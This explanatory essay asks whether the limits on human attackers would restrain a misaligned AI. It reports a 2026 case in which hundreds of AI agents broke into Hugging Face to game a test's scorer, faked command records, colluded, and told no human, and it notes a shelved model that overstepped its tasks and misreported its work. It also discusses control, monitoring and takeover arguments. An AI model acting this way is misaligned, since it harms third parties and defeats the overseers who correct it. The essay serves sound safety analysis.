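There is much less evidence on actual losses than on what models can do. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call in which criminals used AI to imitate his colleagues. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its Claude Code program to steal data from at least 17 organisations and sometimes demanded more than $500,000, though these demands don't establish how much the victims paid.

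These cases show that criminals use AI, but not how much they would have stolen without it. Total losses can't show this either, because they rise and fall for many other reasons, and victims often don't know what tools the attacker used. Verizon's latest figures also end in October 2025, before the models that exceeded AISI's trends.

If Carlini and colleagues are right, investigators should start to see criminals attacking software with only a few thousand users and making ransom demands that refer to what they have read in a victim's files. Attackers should also use a larger share of published vulnerabilities than the 0.2% researchers once observed, since writing another exploit would no longer cost much.

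## Would the limits on human attackers also limit a misaligned AI?

A criminal who runs a language model at ten cents an attempt still needs money mules, competes with other criminals and may fear arrest. A misaligned AI that attacked on its own behalf might face none of these restraints. Whether training produces such an AI is a separate dispute. This section assumes that it has, and that the AI will use any weakness that serves its aims. An AI can have aims without having feelings. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) explains that Yudkowsky and Soares use "want" in a mundane sense, in which a chess engine "wants" to win because it defends its pieces and lays traps.

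The term "misaligned AI" covers two very different attackers. Today's AI agents, programs in which a language model plans and carries out tasks on a computer, work for hours or days on machines that people can switch off. A superhuman AI would plan and invent better than any person. The evidence covers only today's agents, although the most alarming arguments are about a superhuman AI.

### Four accounts of the AI as an attacker

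The attacks that a defender has to plan for depend on the attacker. Arbital says a secure design has to defeat every attack its opponents can think of, so a cleverer opponent gives the defender more attacks to defeat. Yudkowsky and Soares believe that a superintelligence would use science nobody has discovered yet, and a defender can't bound attacks he can't list. They compare humanity to a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing a modern army. Even if the regiment had prepared well for every weapon it knew about, it would face weapons it didn't know about. On this view, a defender shouldn't expect the limits on human attackers to hold for an AI that thinks thousands of times faster and copies itself in minutes.

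The philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks when seeking power would be the better choice from the AI's own point of view. In his 2025 essay *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?*, he compares the AI's best *rogue option*, a plan to gain power its developers didn't intend it to have, with its best alternative. Let s be the chance that the plan succeeds, A what the power is worth to the AI, I its dislike of what it must do to get there, F its dislike of failing, and N the value of the alternative. In a simple version of his framework, the AI goes rogue if

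s(A − I) − (1 − s)F > N.

Carlsmith's example is an employee who could steal $10 million from her company, with even odds of success, and would then have to live on the run. With the invented values A = 10, I = 3, F = 8 and N = 1, the left side is

0.5 × 7 − 0.5 × 8 = −0.5,

so she keeps her job. She would steal only if her chance of success were above 60%.

If success were nearly certain, F would hardly matter. If she also had hundreds of ways to take the money, she could pick one that didn't trouble her conscience, so the term I would also shrink. Carlsmith thinks the classic argument for expecting an AI takeover depends on both conditions, because it imagines an AI that can take over the world easily and by many routes. Such an AI needs only a slight preference for power over its best alternative to attempt a takeover. For a weaker AI, all the terms matter, and developers can try to influence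 each of them. Carlsmith expects that useful agents will be able to plan and will care about results, but he finds it much less clear that their incentives will favour going rogue.

In *AI is easy to control* (2023), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope start from the advantages that AI developers have over employers. An employer can't read an employee's mind, rerun his first day at work a thousand times or adjust his brain after each mistake, but a developer can do something similar to an AI. They also argue that training would tend to break up a secret plot, because it adjusts the whole network to improve performance and would repurpose the parts that support the plot. They estimated the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover at about 1%. Their argument about plots is weaker if the plot barely reduces the AI's performance, or if it makes the AI behave well whenever somebody is scoring it.

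In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish intelligence from power. They argue that an AI gets power when people connect it to things like bank accounts and factories, and that people do this slowly, after the system has proved reliable in less important work. An AI with bad aims would still be subject to least privilege, monitoring and emergency cut-offs. They therefore think people can control AI without first solving alignment, and they want institutions that can absorb the failures that do occur.

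### What did the agents of 2026 want?

In 2026, agents that developers were testing got into other organisations' systems without authorization. In the largest case, about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and the safety group Redwood Research investigated the agents' motives. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) drew on about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning.

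The agents were taking a hacking test in which perhaps 30 to 40% of the tasks were impossible. Many looked for a way to pass anyway, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked. Of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, 97 mentioned information about the scorer or access to it, 66 mentioned a broader interest in infrastructure or passwords, and 21 mentioned wanting to help other agents. They knew the attack was out of bounds, and one wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

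Hundreds of agents broke into a company to pass a test. This supports one part of the argument for worrying about misaligned AI, which is that access to computers and passwords is useful for almost any aim. The case doesn't resemble a plan to take over the world, though, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the agents were running with reduced safeguards.

Defenders did find and stop the agents, but this is only partly reassuring. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut out the remaining agents on 13 July, but most of the others had stopped the day before, all at about the same time. Wijk and colleagues think that some outside process ended those runs, but they don't know whether anyone ended them because of the attack. OpenAI also missed an earlier chance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring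 tool flagged suspicious activity by agents on 27 June, and that on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue.

The agents also hardly tried to hide from people. They often wrote about getting around automated checks but very rarely about deceiving humans. The fact that they were discovered is good evidence that defenders can catch similarly capable agents that make little effort to hide. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra thinks the agents could easily have been sneakier if they had been trying to fool human investigators.

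### Gain and cost

Most human attackers leave most targets alone because an attack wouldn't pay. A thief has to turn access into money, which requires buyers or money mules. An AI that wants computing power or information can directly use whatever it steals, and its developer pays for the electricity. It may also value something that no defender would expect an attacker to want, such as details of a scoring program.

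Agents do respond to other kinds of deterrents. One of the agents that attacked OpenAI's test dropped an extra method of cheating because it estimated that the method would help in less than 5% of cases and might carry a more than 20% risk of failing the task. Developers can use this sensitivity by limiting what an agent stands to gain. Carlsmith points out that an agent with ten minutes to finish some code has no time to benefit from hacking into extra computers. Many useful tasks are short, but developers also want AI that can help a company grow over five years, and such an AI would have time to use any power it gained.

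An AI that could take over easily would have almost no downside to trying. Its developers would then be relying on the AI to be satisfied with the alternative or not to want the power.

### Punishment

The threat of punishment seems to restrain some human attackers, especially states, which have a lot to lose. The police can't arrest an AI, but its developer can shut it down, delete it or retrain it. Whether that threat deters the AI depends on how much it dislikes failure (F), which nobody knows how to read from a model's weights.

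The behavior of the 2026 agents suggests that losing one copy may be a weak deterrent. To help the others learn about the scorer, some agents ran experiments that were likely to end their own runs or ruin their own tasks. One that had most of its budget left hesitated, then wrote "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." It believed it had already spoiled its chance of passing, so it had little to lose. If 1,000 copies share an aim, losing one barely sets that aim back, while a developer that retrained the whole model would set it back much more.

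This threat can also backfire. Suppose the employee in Carlsmith's example expects to lose her job whatever she does, so that N falls from 1 to −4. She would then steal if her chance of success were above

(−4 + 8) / (10 − 3 + 8) ≈ 27%,

instead of 60%. In the same way, an AI that expects its developer to replace its aims next month has less reason to wait. Retraining deters an AI only if the AI believes that good behaviour would prevent it.

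### Skilled labour

Even the leading states have few people who can carry out the hardest attacks, and in RAND's estimate they give top priority to only a handful of operations at a time. Developers can run a trained model as many times as they have chips for. If 10,000 copies each did the work of an expert at ten times human speed, around the clock instead of for eight hours, they would do

10,000 × 10 × 3 = 300,000 expert working days every day.

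The real output would be lower because agents in large groups interfere with one another. In the Hugging Face attack, some agents repeated one another's work or overwrote shared files, and one allowed only about 40 seconds for objections to a risky plan. Even so, they found a serious weakness early on 11 July and had spread through much of the company's infrastructure by the next morning. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July, which was quick compared with Mandiant's median of 14 days just to detect an intruder. That was still too slow to satisfy P > D + R, the condition that a defence must hold for longer than it takes to detect and stop the attack.

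Copying removes the shortage of labour that limits human attackers, but two things may make up for this. The copies need chips, which the chips' owners can switch off as long as the AI hasn't moved to computers they don't control. Defenders can also run copies of their own. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how language models helped detect the attack and then worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. But the first models the company tried refused the job, because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The attacking agents' safeguards had been loosened for the test, so for a time the defenders were more restricted than the attackers. The company then switched to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

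### Partial knowledge

A human outsider has to work out what a network contains and who is watching it, but an AI that works for its developer is already an insider. It may write the company's code, read its internal documents and help build the systems that monitor it, so firewalls and login checks don't protect against it. People may hand over power slowly, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, but that also gives little protection while an AI is used only inside the company. The main model in the Hugging Face attack was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so no customer or regulator had the chance to limit its access.

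An insider can still be badly mistaken. The 2026 agents worked out the answers to their tasks within hours, but thought the scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating. Hundreds of them spent days trying to fool this check, but as far as Wijk and colleagues know, it didn't exist, and the agents could have passed by submitting the answers.

Secrecy can help developers for the same reason. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) notes that an AI will find it hard to fool a final inspection if it doesn't know which tests to expect and can't practise against them. The advantage shrinks if developers use the same test to choose which version of a model to keep, because they will gradually select models that pass it, whether or not those models are safe.

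Belrose and Pope's case for control is strongest here, because developers can study a model far more closely than any company can study a human attacker. They can read its written reasoning and rerun it under different conditions. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold when it ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. That is a large improvement, but developers run models in very large numbers. If a model misbehaved in 3% of runs under test conditions and 0.03% under ordinary ones, a million ordinary runs would still include about 300 that went wrong.

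Inspection has limits too. Yudkowsky and Soares say that nobody can look at the billions of numbers in a model and see what behaviour they produce. A model's written reasoning is easier to read, but it is only a reliable guide while it is honest. About 7% of the transcripts in the investigation contained false records of commands, all apparently small tests of a method for deceiving the scorer. The agents showed no sign of trying to falsify their reasoning. Wijk and colleagues had too much text to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They found no sign that it had lied to them, but weren't confident they would have noticed.

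### Rivalry

Criminals compete for victims, cheat one another and sometimes inform on one another. Secrets are hard to keep in a large group for this reason. If each of 700 conspirators had an independent 1% chance of informing, the chance of at least one informer would be

1 − 0.99⁷⁰⁰ ≈ 99.9%.

Wijk and colleagues found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried. Of the 533 agents active on the agents' main message board while the attack was growing, over 90% joined in. They freely shared their discoveries with one another, even when this didn't help with their own tasks. Difficulty reporting the attack may explain some of the silence, because a few agents wrote that they saw no easy way to do it. Training may also have contributed, since OpenAI had trained its agents to collaborate in certain cases.

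Carlsmith gives two reasons AIs might cooperate. They may want the same thing, which is likely for copies with identical weights, or they may want different things and make a deal. Even identical copies could be rivals if each wanted power for itself. According to Arbital, superintelligences would probably be able to cooperate even when their goals differ. It cites formal work on the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, although both do better if they cooperate than if they betray each other. In that work, programs that can examine each other's code find ways to cooperate. Nobody can yet read a neural network's intentions from its weights, so today's AIs have no comparable way to check whether a partner will keep its word. The 2026 agents had trouble confirming even who had sent a message, and eventually began signing their messages.

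Developers can try to restore some rivalry by having one AI watch another. Carlsmith suggests that the watcher could be a narrow system without long-term aims, since checking code for hidden flaws doesn't require any. Using a watcher that another company trained by different methods would also help, because models with the same training are likely to fail in the same way. About 5% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack were GPT-5.6 Sol, so a second OpenAI model didn't protect against the first.

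A monitor must also withstand deliberate attack. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* describes an AI that learned to exploit KataGo, a superhuman program for the board game Go. Trained with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, it won 97% of its games against one version. A misaligned AI might fool a much more capable monitor in the same way. The result also suggests that a superhuman AI might have weaknesses that defenders could exploit.

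### Recovery and learning

Companies survive most attacks because they can recover with the help of something the attacker hasn't reached, such as an offline backup or an honest bank. Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen passwords, and OpenAI announced changes to its testing. Carlsmith would call this a *local* vulnerability, one where a failure does limited damage. With a *global* vulnerability, a failure to restrain AI could cause humanity to permanently lose control of its future.

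Yudkowsky and Soares argue that practice on local failures won't prepare anyone for the global one. An AI that developers can safely test is too weak to kill everyone, so no test covers an AI strong enough to do it. They compare relying on such tests to expecting a spacecraft to survive near Mars because it worked on Earth. Kraus replies that they don't make clear why there should be such a sharp divide between the weaker AIs and the stronger ones. If ability grows in small steps, developers can use each generation of AI to help make the next one safe.

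The difference between the two kinds of failure is easy to state in numbers. Suppose each of ten generations of AI has an independent 5% chance of a serious failure. If people can survive the failures, they can learn from each one. If the first failure is final, the chance of losing everything is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%.

Cotra thinks the change could come soon. She wrote that, compared with the cheating researchers knew of six months earlier, the Hugging Face attack felt "more than 50% of the way" to a full AI takeover. She expects that within six months agents will probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. Such agents could weaken the company's monitoring and recruit its newer models, and people outside might not notice until governments depended on those models. This is one investigator's personal forecast, and every step after the hidden operation is speculative.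 But the hidden operation would itself remove the usual basis for recovery, because the intruder would already have reached the monitors and backups the company relied on.

### Computation and physics

The limits of computation apply to an AI as much as to anyone else. An attacker with a trillion fast computers would need about 11 billion years to try every 128-bit key, so an AI with a million times as much computing power would still need about 11,000 years. An AI that wanted to escape would also have to copy its weights to another computer, and a limit on outgoing data would slow it as much as it would slow a person stealing them.

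These guarantees are narrow. RSA keys are safe only while factoring large numbers stays hard, and an AI far better at mathematics than people might find a faster method. It could also trick people instead. Arbital notes that the easiest way to get a password is often to phone someone and pretend to be from the IT department.

Physical limits are harder to use in a threat model because nobody knows how close to them a superhuman AI would get. New medicines and weapons depend on experiments, which take time. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to replace many experiments with simulations, learn more from existing data and use its first results to build faster laboratories. Kraus accepts that these methods could greatly speed up research, but doubts that a moderately superhuman AI would find them easy. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that some events are too random for any intelligence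 to predict well, and that even a very capable AI may not forecast world politics much better than trained people do. If they are right, an AI planning a takeover would have to take risks, which in Carlsmith's framework give it a reason to hold back.

### What the disagreement depends on

**How capable is the AI compared with its defenders?** The 2026 agents broke into a well-run technology company but misunderstood the test they were taking, and people with similar AI tools could reconstruct most of what they did. Ordinary limits work reasonably well when attackers and defenders are this closely matched. Carlsmith expects that restraining a superintelligence will require defenders nearly as intelligent, and these will mostly be other AIs that might also go rogue. Belrose and Pope would answer that developers can shape those AIs' values long before they become that capable.

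**Do copies fail together?** If copies of an AI tend to fail together, a thousand AI guards add little more protection than one. One of OpenAI's lessons from the attack is that security controls should be independent of one another. In the attack, 700 agents stayed silent, which suggests that copies do tend to fail together, at least when the same situation tempts all of them. One agent did recognise the attack as malicious and stay out of it, and another blocked a plan to email a stranger for access, but neither told a human. Researchers could measure the tendency by giving many copies of a model, and models from different companies, the same chance to misbehave and the same easy way to report misbehaviour.

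**Can people survive the first serious failure?** Narayanan and Kapoor believe people can, if institutions are resilient and nobody gives an untested system too much power. Yudkowsky and Soares believe people would not survive the first failure of a superintelligence. Surviving small failures can't settle the question, because both sides expect it.

| Limit | Effect on human attackers | Why it may lapse for an AI | What may hold or replace it |
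|---|---|---|---|
| Gain must exceed cost | Most targets aren't worth attacking | It needs no buyer or money mule, and its developer pays the bills | Short tasks, small possible gains, an acceptable alternative |
| Fear of punishment | Deters states from the worst attacks, and perhaps some criminals | Nobody can arrest it, and losing one copy may cost its aim little | Shutdown or retraining of the whole model, if the AI thinks good behaviour prevents it |
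| Scarce skilled labour | Few teams can carry out the hardest attacks | Fast copies can do expert work in parallel | Control of chips, and AI that works for defenders |
| Partial knowledge | Outsiders have to explore before they can do damage | It works inside the company and may help build its defences | Secret tests, inspection of its reasoning, reruns under other conditions |
| Rivalry | Attackers compete and inform on one another | Copies share weights and often aims | Narrow monitors, models with different training, easy ways to report |
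| Recovery and learning | Victims restore their systems and fix the flaw | The first failure of a superhuman AI may be permanent | Gradual increases in ability, and backups and monitors that the AI can't reach |
| Computation and physics | Nobody can try every 128-bit key | It may find new mathematics or go around the barrier | Long keys, limits on outgoing data, the time that experiments take |

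## How do AI developers accept the remaining risk from their own models?

Developers keep training and releasing models while these disagreements remain open, so someone at each company has to decide whether a model that might be misaligned is safe enough to run. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began to describe such decisions in more detail. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, counts the model itself among the possible attackers. One danger it describes is that an AI the company's staff rely on heavily might influence the training of its successors, or manipulate the evidence people use to judge their safety.

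### What is a safety case?

A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the practice to safety-critical industries. In *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), "safe enough" means that the system poses no unacceptable risk, so a safety case can allow for some remaining risk. The stated use limits the claim, much as a threat model limits a security claim. An argument for running a model on isolated computers wouldn't justify giving it access to customers' bank accounts.

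Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on the model Claude Opus 4.6 is built in a similar way, from claims that each have their own evidence. Three of them concern the model's aims:

- Experience with earlier models and the incentives in training make dangerous aims unlikely from the start.
- Tests before release found no dangerous and coherent misaligned goals.
- The model couldn't have undermined those tests, partly because it is unreliable at complex tasks.

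Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers the company's models together, begins its argument about sabotage the same way. The clinic's assessor didn't need the third claim, because a patient database doesn't change its behavior to pass an inspection.

Some invented figures show how the claims support one another. Suppose 2% of models trained in a certain way have dangerous aims, and the tests expose nine in ten of those without ever raising a false alarm. If a model passes, the chance that it has dangerous aims is

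(0.02 × 0.1) / (0.02 × 0.1 + 0.98) ≈ 0.2%.

If dangerous models could fool the tests half the time, the figure would be about 1%. If they could always fool the tests, the developer would learn nothing from a pass and the figure would stay at 2%. Anthropic recognises this problem. Once AI does much of the research behind a risk assessment, Anthropic wants analysts to consider that AI systems may have manipulated much of the key evidence.

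### Who approves Anthropic's risk reports?

Anthropic promises a risk report every three to six months. For each threat, its experts describe what the models can do, how they behave and which defences are in place. They then assess the remaining risk, which security engineers call residual risk, and explain whether the benefits justify it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the company's scaling policy, approve the report and make the final decision about developing and deploying the models. They send their decision to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees who choose some of the company's directors.

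Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy committed the company to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever its competitors did. Version 3, which took effect in February 2026, separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. For example, it recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that their AI won't carry out sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a global catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet this standard but doesn't guarantee that it will. The company says it made the change because if one careful developer paused, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

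Suppose five companies each create an independent 1% chance of a catastrophe. The total risk is

1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 4.9%,

and if one company stops, the other four still create a risk of

1 − 0.99⁴ ≈ 3.9%.

Each company can truthfully say that stopping alone would leave most of the danger in place. If all five reason this way, the risk stays at 4.9%. Anthropic's policy partly addresses this. It requires the company to acknowledge when its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms. If a comparison with competitors plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the trust must also approve the report. Anthropic also commits to delaying a highly capable model until it has a strong safety argument, but only while it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up.

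The blogger thezvi objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises on which many people had based important decisions. The employee who led the drafting replies in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some of the old requirements were distorting the company's safety work. The research organisation GovAI concludes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't keep. That is a good argument against empty promises, but outsiders can now more easily hold Anthropic to explaining its decisions than to stopping.

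### Claude Opus 5: a release

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. The accompanying safety document, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), justifies the release largely by comparison with an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, whose alignment risk the company had already rated "very low". Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Fable 5, and testers found no new alignment properties that concerned them. In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi quotes the rating as "very low, but higher than for models released before Mythos Preview".

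This resembles Kroger's test for military software, which asks whether the new version is safer than the one already running. It is a sensible use of earlier work, but any mistake in the assessment of Fable 5 carries over to Opus 5. Small increases can also add up. If each new model were 10% riskier than the last and nobody noticed the difference, the risk after ten releases would have grown by a factor of

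1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6.

Anthropic's remark about the models before Mythos Preview helps here, because it compares Opus 5 with a more distant starting point.

"Very low" is as vague as "moderate" in a security assessment, since a reasonable person could use it for a 1 in 10,000 or a 1 in a million chance of catastrophe. In February 2026 Anthropic admitted that ruling out that a model had crossed its threshold for automating AI research required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It therefore promised sabotage reports for its most capable models even if they didn't cross the threshold.

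The LessWrong post *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* examines the same rating for Opus 5's predecessor. It argues that some of Anthropic's reassuring conclusions rest on comparisons or tests that the company's own findings put in doubt. The post doesn't claim that Opus 4.8 was unsafe, and it praises the card for being thorough and honest about its limits. An outsider could hardly have made the criticism without that detail.

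### GPT-6.1 Astra: a refusal

In late September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because of two problems in internal tests (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The model didn't always tell users accurately what it had done, and it went beyond the tasks they had authorised without checking with them. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI still hoped to train the same base model further and use it for later releases.

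The decision shows that test results can stop a launch. But OpenAI lost less by it than it might have, because it could keep selling GPT-6 Astra, which had come out less than a month earlier. According to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, chief executive Sam Altman described the decision as part of the normal course of business, since the model wouldn't have been good for users. Commercial and safety reasons therefore both favored stopping the launch. The decision would be harder if customers loved a model but its aims worried the testers.

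The next day OpenAI published guidelines for an earlier stage, deciding whether to start a training run. They apply to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and a grader rewards success. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that they don't cover deployment. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings unexpected behaviour.

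Under the guidelines, staff record dissenting views before a run, describe the remaining risks, and get approval from the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. thezvi thinks this is a good list to aim for but doubts it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He would also give the board and the technical staff a veto, so that the decision doesn't rest with one level of management.

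OpenAI had put some of this into practice by November. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages: research on isolated computers, use by employees, and release to customers. A model needs a safety review to move to the next stage. The company's Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

### What can outside evaluators see?

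In September Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI. On 16 November the company signed agreements with METR and three other AI research groups, which it calls embedded assessors. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out the terms:

| Assessor | What it examines | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, two public reports |
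| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Sets its own priorities within an agreed scope |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, no public results on models that only OpenAI uses |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo's work follows the form of a safety case. It will test four claims: that training didn't reward subversion, that demanding tests don't elicit it, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that people could detect the reasoning behind it. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but it can't ask for cuts merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally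 confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

Critics don't think this is the access Altman promised. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that in many cases OpenAI approves who is on the assessors' teams and chooses which staff they may talk to. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

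The scope of the four projects is a more important limit than the missing messages. thezvi observes that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, so an assessor can find a fault in a model or a test without learning whether managers ignored an earlier warning about it.

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI linked the assessments to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which it had agreed to have its safety controls independently assessed. President Trump and six technology companies signed the accord in September 2026. The accord is voluntary, so a company would break no law by choosing weak assessors.

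Anthropic's policy requires outside review when a risk report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out information that matters for judging the risk. A model is highly capable if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has probably helped to double the pace of progress. The trust can also request a review at any time. It approves the choice of reviewers, who must have no financial interest in Anthropic and who publish their disagreements. These terms are stronger than OpenAI's, but review is automatic only for models powerful enough to transform AI research.

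### How do these decisions compare with an authorization to operate?

| | Authorization to operate | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who signs? | A senior official of the agency | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, sometimes also the board and the trust | For training runs, the research lead, head of safety and chief scientist |
| Who assesses independently? | An assessor whose findings the system's owner can't edit | Outside reviewers, in certain cases | Four groups with agreed scopes |
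| What evidence is required? | Tests of each chosen control | Tests of abilities and behaviour, defences, and an analysis of the remaining risk | Evidence of aligned behaviour, and safety cases still in development |
| When does it expire? | On a set date, or never if monitoring is good enough | A new report every three to six months | A new review at each stage |
| Who bears the loss? | The agency and the people in its records | The company, its customers and the public | The company, its customers and the public |

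Government officials and AI executives who accept a system's remaining risk are in more similar positions than they seem. The official who authorizes a government system also works for the agency that wants to use it, and the Office of Personnel Management kept its systems running against its auditors' advice. But an AI company's executives may also make a lot of money from a release. Anthropic bars its outside reviewers from having a financial interest in the company, but it can't apply that rule to its own chief executive.

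The evidence differs more between the clinic and the AI developer. An assessor can test whether the clinic's old logins still work and get a yes or no. Nobody has an equally direct test for a model's aims, so the developer's signatory has to weigh several kinds of indirect evidence.

A system may not run without authorization, so an authorization that expires forces a new decision. Anthropic's policy sets deadlines for reports, but a model isn't switched off if its report is late. Anthropic and OpenAI can still act between reviews. After a model in training got limited access to the Internet on 20 September, OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. It has since built a control that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

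### Has the public accepted the risk?

When a developer writes down its risk decisions, critics can attack a particular claim, as the LessWrong post did, and the developer can correct rules that turn out to be wrong. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026 and published the changes. If a developer released models without a written argument for accepting the risk, outsiders would have to guess which dangers it had considered.

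David Robinson, who helped write OpenAI's framework for severe risks and oversaw its safety reports for 12 model launches, thinks the approach is too loose. CNA's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'* reports that he resigned and called for safeguards closer to those of nuclear power and aviation. He objected that OpenAI relies on releasing systems and then strengthening safeguards when problems emerge. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is consistent with that reply, but OpenAI itself decides when slowing down is necessary.

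Anthropic concedes part of this objection. It thinks it would probably be best if third parties decided which developers must argue that their systems are safe and which arguments are good enough. Until such bodies exist, the companies judge their own arguments, and the people a mistake would harm have no say. For example, Hugging Face never agreed to be a target in OpenAI's tests, nor did the relatives listed in OPM's files agree to its weak logins.

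thezvi argues that some expected damage from training is acceptable if OpenAI can easily afford to compensate for it and does so. The security researcher Sean Heelan took a stricter view, that a company should train models this way only if it can guarantee they won't interfere with other businesses or public infrastructure.

State governments have turned to the courts. Florida's attorney general asked for an emergency order to halt ChatGPT's development until third parties approve its guardrails. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general alleged that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A court can order a company to pay for a break-in or to stop before the next one, but nobody could collect damages if a catastrophe wiped out the company, the court and the victims.
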